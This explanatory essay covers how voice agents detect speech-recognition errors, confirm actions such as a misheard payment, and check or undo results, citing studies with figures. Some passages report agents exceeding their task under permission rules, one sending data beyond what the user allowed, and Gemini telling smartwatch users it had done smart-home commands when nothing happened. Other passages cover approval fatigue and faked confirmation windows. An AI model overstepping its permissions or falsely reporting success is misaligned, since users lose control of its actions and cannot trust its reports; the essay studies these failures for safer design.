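If a speech recogniser scores "fifteen" and "fifty" almost equally, it can pass on a low confidence score or an alternative transcript. Some older dialogue systems used word confusion networks, which Xu, Xu and colleagues mention in their survey of voice agents. These networks list the alternatives for each position in a sentence, so the agent can tell which word to ask about.

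A confidence score for the whole sentence can be fairly informative. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) used 480 recordings to choose a threshold for Google's recogniser. The threshold flagged 85% of the sentences with an error, but also a quarter of those without one. It would probably do slightly worse on new recordings, since they chose it to suit these 480.

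Finding which word is wrong is harder. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small detectors on a speech recogniser's internal data. One was trained to detect words misrecognised because the sound was poor, and another to detect words misrecognised in clear sound, such as unfamiliar names or words spoken with an accent. The table compares these detectors with an ordinary confidence measure set to give the same rate of false alarms.

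| Speech | Correct words flagged by mistake | Wrong words found by confidence measure | Wrong words found by new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear financial calls | 4.0% | 23.7% | 58.0% |
| Clear accented English | 1.1% | 13.3% | 39.4% |
| Distorted financial calls | 9.6% | 41.6% | 52.3% |

The new detector did better in all three cases, although the ordinary measure found more errors on one of four unfamiliar test sets. False alarms are also a problem. If each correct word has an independent 4% chance of being flagged, about a third of perfectly transcribed ten-word requests will contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.96¹⁰).

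Confidence scores also can't reveal a deleted word, because the recogniser produced nothing to score. If a user says, "Don't send Tom fifty dollars," and the transcript loses the first word, every remaining word may have a high score. Peng and colleagues built a separate detector for missing words. It found 45% of them on average and 63% when stretches of sound had dropped out, but only 20% to 24% when the problem was noise, echo or lost network data.

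### Comparing two transcripts

In *Significant ASR Error Detection for Conversational Voice Assistants*, Harvill, Khaziev and colleagues at Amazon trained a language model to compare Alexa's transcript with a correct one and decide whether the meaning had changed enough to make the assistant fail. Transcribing "when is Beyoncé's concert" as "when is beyond says concert" would count as a serious error, but the extra "off" in "turn off kitchen lights off" would not.

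They tested it on 1,046 interactions, of which people had labelled 746 and the other 300 contained no recognition errors.

| Method | Share of serious errors found | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate with a threshold | 93% | 51% |
| Amazon's earlier system | 33% | 84% |
| New detector | 80% | 85% |

This detector is meant to show engineers afterwards which errors to fix. It could not have stopped the payment to Tom, because it needs a correct transcript, which nobody has while the user is still waiting. Harvill and colleagues suggest that a larger recogniser could supply a second transcript to compare against, but they didn't test this. For a payment, simply comparing the amounts in the two transcripts would be enough, provided the second recogniser didn't make the same mistake.

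### Asking about the doubtful part

The best clarifying question depends on why the speech recogniser failed. If a passing lorry drowned out the amount, the agent can ask the user to repeat it. If the recogniser confuses this user's "fifty" with "fifteen" even in a quiet room, repeating the word will probably fail too, so the agent should ask for the digits. Peng and colleagues' system asks for a repetition or a quieter room in the first case, and for an explanation or a spelling in the second.

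After up to three rounds of questions, the word error rate fell from 17.6% to 12.1% on noisy financial speech and from 6.1% to 4.7% on Indian-accented English. On clear read speech, a language model did about as well correcting the transcript without asking questions. Questions therefore seem most useful when the sound or accent is difficult for the recogniser.

GPT-5.2 simulated all the users in these conversations, and a synthesiser spoke their replies in one clear voice. When the replies had the original speaker's accent, the final error rate for Indian-accented English rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, so the clear voice accounted for about a third of the improvement. Real users might also answer less helpfully, although scores changed little when the simulated users were vague or impatient.

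Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, address a related problem, which is when a question is worth the interruption. Their system estimates how many errors a clearer repetition would fix, and asks only about the words in doubt ("I didn't catch what you said between…"). In simplified form, it asks the speaker to repeat *n* words if:

expected errors fixed > *c* + *n* × *d*

Here *c* is the penalty for interrupting and *d* is the penalty for each repeated word. On recordings of meetings and dinner parties, this approach cut the word error rate by up to 24%. When set so that 70% of its flags were correct, the system found 10% to 49% of the errors, depending on the recordings.

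The formula weights every error equally, as the word error rate does, but a payment agent would have to give a doubtful amount much more weight than a doubtful "please". Asking about a value also doesn't guarantee a correction, since the voice agents in *τ-Elicitation* often questioned a value and still saved a wrong one.

### Confirming aloud

Only the user knows the right amount, so asking for confirmation can catch an error that no score reveals. But the question has to include the final values, because a user who said "fifty" would answer yes to "Shall I send the money to Tom?" even if the agent had the wrong amount. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends taking those values from the actual tool call instead of the agent's description of it, and checking again if the call changes after the user has reviewed it.

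The system also has to recognise the answer correctly. In Portland, the Echo mistook background talk for "right". *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?* (Keverenge, 2026) reports a similar failure, in which Google's assistant responded to its own voice. One user described Gemini hearing its own spoken confirmation of a timer and setting the same timer again. Google acknowledged that the assistant was interrupting itself on some devices and began releasing a fix. A duplicate payment would do more harm than a duplicate timer. Payment software can prevent duplicates by giving each request its own number and processing only one request with that number.

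People miss many errors by ear, even if the system recognises every answer perfectly. In *Identifying speech input errors through audio-only interaction* (Hong and Findlater, 2018), listeners missed more than half of the recognition errors when a synthetic voice read the text back. Pauses between words helped, but repeating the whole text didn't. Experience with synthetic speech may not help much either. In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* (Hong, Vaing and colleagues, 2020), 12 blind participants found only 40% of the errors, not significantly different from 12 sighted participants.

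Nowrin and Vertanen tried to direct listeners' attention to doubtful results. Forty-eight people dictated sentences, listened to the transcripts and decided whether each contained an error.

| How the voice read the text | Correct decisions | Time to listen and decide |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when confidence was low | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
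| Beep when confidence was low | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Only the difference between 76% and 85% was statistically significant, so the advantage over normal speed could be due to chance. These figures also include correct decisions about sentences with no errors. When the participants had to locate the errors, they found 49% of wrong words, 62% of missing words and 2% of added words.

Those people knew they were looking for errors and were probably somewhere quiet, so a driver would likely do worse. The mistake in the payment to Tom is also hard to notice, because "fifteen" sounds like "fifty" to the user as well as to the recogniser. Reading the amount aloud as "one-five dollars" would make the mistake easier to catch.

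### Confirming on a screen

The numbers 15 and 50 are easy to tell apart on a screen, and a tap avoids speech recognition errors, but the user still has to look. *Desirable Unfamiliarity* (2025) tracked the eyes of 20 people as they dictated and found that they spent only 7% to 11% of that time actively reading the text. People might look more carefully at a separate request to approve a payment, but the result suggests that a live transcript is not a sufficient check.

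People can also mistake the source of what they see on a screen. In two large surveys for *Who am I Talking to?* (2026), participants correctly identified the source of an element, such as the operating system, an app or a website, only 55% of the time on a computer and 53% on a phone. An attacker might therefore be able to fake a confirmation window.

How much the approval window shows makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file it had built from the full invoices. The file name and recipient looked normal.

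| What the window displayed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to explain the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from explaining the consequence is uncertain, since the data are compatible with a change anywhere from a drop of 20 points to a rise of 4. Explaining the consequence still suits a payment, because "Tom gets $15, which leaves $35 of his invoice unpaid" would be harder to overlook than the amount alone.

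### Approval out of habit

These volunteers had good reason to be careful, because half of the requests were unsafe. In ordinary use nearly all requests are safe, and people get used to approving them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That high rate doesn't prove carelessness, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command.

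Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline. Anthropic published these figures to support making the automated check the default. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But this doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, because the testers were in the same artificial setting throughout.

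The automated check would not have caught the payment error. It flags commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and sending Tom $15 is no more dangerous than sending him $50. Detecting the error requires evidence of what the user said.

Too many approval requests also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent take any action without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. Another 31 involved requests that didn't make clear what would happen. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

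Even when users write permission rules in advance, an agent can still go beyond its task if the rules only require it to ask first, because users may approve the action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 114 of the 140 rules that participants wrote only required the agent to ask. Under these rules, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had approved 133 of them.

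*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some existing agents that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of every step. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They evidently read the plans more closely, although many of those rejections may reflect preferences rather than safety concerns. A user who approved a plan to "pay Tom" would also miss a wrong amount unless the plan included it.

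### Confirming on a separate device

A bank can send the details of a payment to the customer's phone and require a code from that message before it pays. The code doesn't pass through the voice agent's microphone. An attacker who controls the agent may not control the phone, just as the attacker in AudioHijack didn't control the user's reply.

The customer still has to compare the details. Innovations Report's *Human error puts online banking security at risk* describes a 2007 study at Queensland University of Technology in which people used a simulated bank that sent codes by text message. The researchers changed the account number to imitate an attack. The attacks succeeded 21% of the time when at least five digits were different and 61% of the time when only one was.

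People would probably do better with the payment to Tom, because $15 is much easier to check than a long account number. The results for the three kinds of confirmation are not directly comparable, because the tasks were so different and none involved a misheard amount. A message to a separate device is the strongest design but the least convenient, and people would start to approve these messages out of habit too if they received one every time they turned on a light.

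### Checking what happened

After an action, the agent should check whether it worked. Xu and colleagues describe a sequence in which the system observes the new state, compares it with the intended one, repairs any difference and tells the user the result.

In September 2026, dozens of smartwatch owners complained that Google's Gemini assistant said it had carried out their commands to lights, air conditioners and vacuum cleaners when nothing had happened (McNeal, 2026, *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*). The assistant worked normally on phones and smart speakers. A user at home might notice that the light was still off, but someone at work who had asked Gemini to switch off a heater at home would have no reason to doubt its answer.

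The cause is not public. An agent could probably have caught the fault by reading each device's state before replying, as long as the reading came from the device itself and not from a record of the commands sent. Two weeks later, *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* (Horne, 2026) reported that Google had announced a fix, but that some drivers now found Gemini refusing such commands. The refusals were inconvenient, but they let drivers know that they had to do something else.

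This kind of check wouldn't expose the misheard payment, because the agent asked the bank to send $15 and the bank's record shows a payment of $15. To catch the error, the check has to compare the payment with something that didn't come from the faulty transcript, such as the invoice, a fresh transcript of the recording or the user's memory. If the agent reports "I've sent Tom $15" instead of "Done", the user has another chance to notice the mistake.

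Checking the state also matters when the result is unclear. If the bank doesn't reply in time, the payment may or may not have gone through. An agent that tries again without checking could pay Tom twice, so it should look for the first payment before sending another.

### Undoing a mistake

Some actions are easy to reverse. The user can switch a light off again, and a calendar can restore a deleted appointment if it keeps the old version. Other actions allow only compensation, which repairs the damage without undoing the action. If a recogniser error sends Tom $15 instead of $50, the user can send another $35. If it sends him $50 instead of $15, the user has to ask for $35 back. A payment sent to a stranger by mistake may be impossible to recover.

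A short delay can make an action easier to reverse. If the agent announces the payment and holds it for a minute, the user can cancel it without Tom's help. This only works if the user hears the announcement and notices the error in time. But some actions can't wait, such as the emergency braking that Uber's test car delayed.

### Matching the check to the stakes

Every confirmation takes time, including when nothing is wrong. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *q* the chance that the user catches the mistake, *H* the harm if nobody does, and *t* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile on average if:

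*p* × *q* × *H* > *t*

Suppose 2% of requests are wrong, a spoken confirmation takes 4.5 seconds, and users catch half of the mistakes when asked to confirm. Asking is then justified only if a mistake would waste more than 450 seconds, or seven and a half minutes. The agent should therefore ask before sending a payment, which could take hours to recover from a stranger, but not before switching off a light, because correcting that mistake takes a few seconds.

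If habit led users to catch only 5% of mistakes, the harm from a mistake would have to exceed 75 minutes for a question to be worth asking. Unnecessary questions therefore waste time and make the important ones less effective. More detailed questions have drawbacks too. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took about twice as long with the fullest information as with a short description, and they approved slightly fewer legitimate actions.

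Reversibility is a good basis for deciding when an agent should ask for confirmation, because it determines how much harm will remain after someone notices an error. The agent often can't judge how likely an error is, since a plausible mishearing can have a high confidence score, but a developer can usually work out in advance which actions are hard to undo.

| Action | If it goes wrong | Reasonable check |
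|---|---|---|
| Switch on a light | The user switches it off | Act, then confirm the light's state |
| Send a small sum to a friend | The friend can return it, or the user can send more | State the amount and allow time to cancel |
| Pay a new recipient a large sum | The money may be gone | Confirm the amount and recipient on a separate device |
| Unlock a door | A stranger may already be inside | Require a PIN or a tap on an unlocked phone |

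*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents in general. Software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The risk depends on how reversible the action is and how much damage it could do. An action sorted into the wrong group either causes needless questions or goes ahead unchecked. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the request sent to a person should also include whether they can undo the action.

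Automated checks can handle some of the remaining cases without asking people more questions. Hossain and colleagues tested software that traces where an agent's files came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. For one agent, it cut the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%, with little loss of legitimate work. People still have to answer the questions that software can't, such as whether they said "fifty".

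In medicine, a single mistake can outweigh many correct answers. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes evaluating voice systems in six areas, from recognising clinically important words to making sure that patients understand the reply and can act on it. A serious failure in one area could block a system's release, however well it did in the others. In Hussein's hypothetical example, a Somali-language system that follows up patients after surgery misses a warning sign and fails despite a good average score. Hussein describes the framework as an untested proposal, with no evidence yet that it improves patient outcomes.
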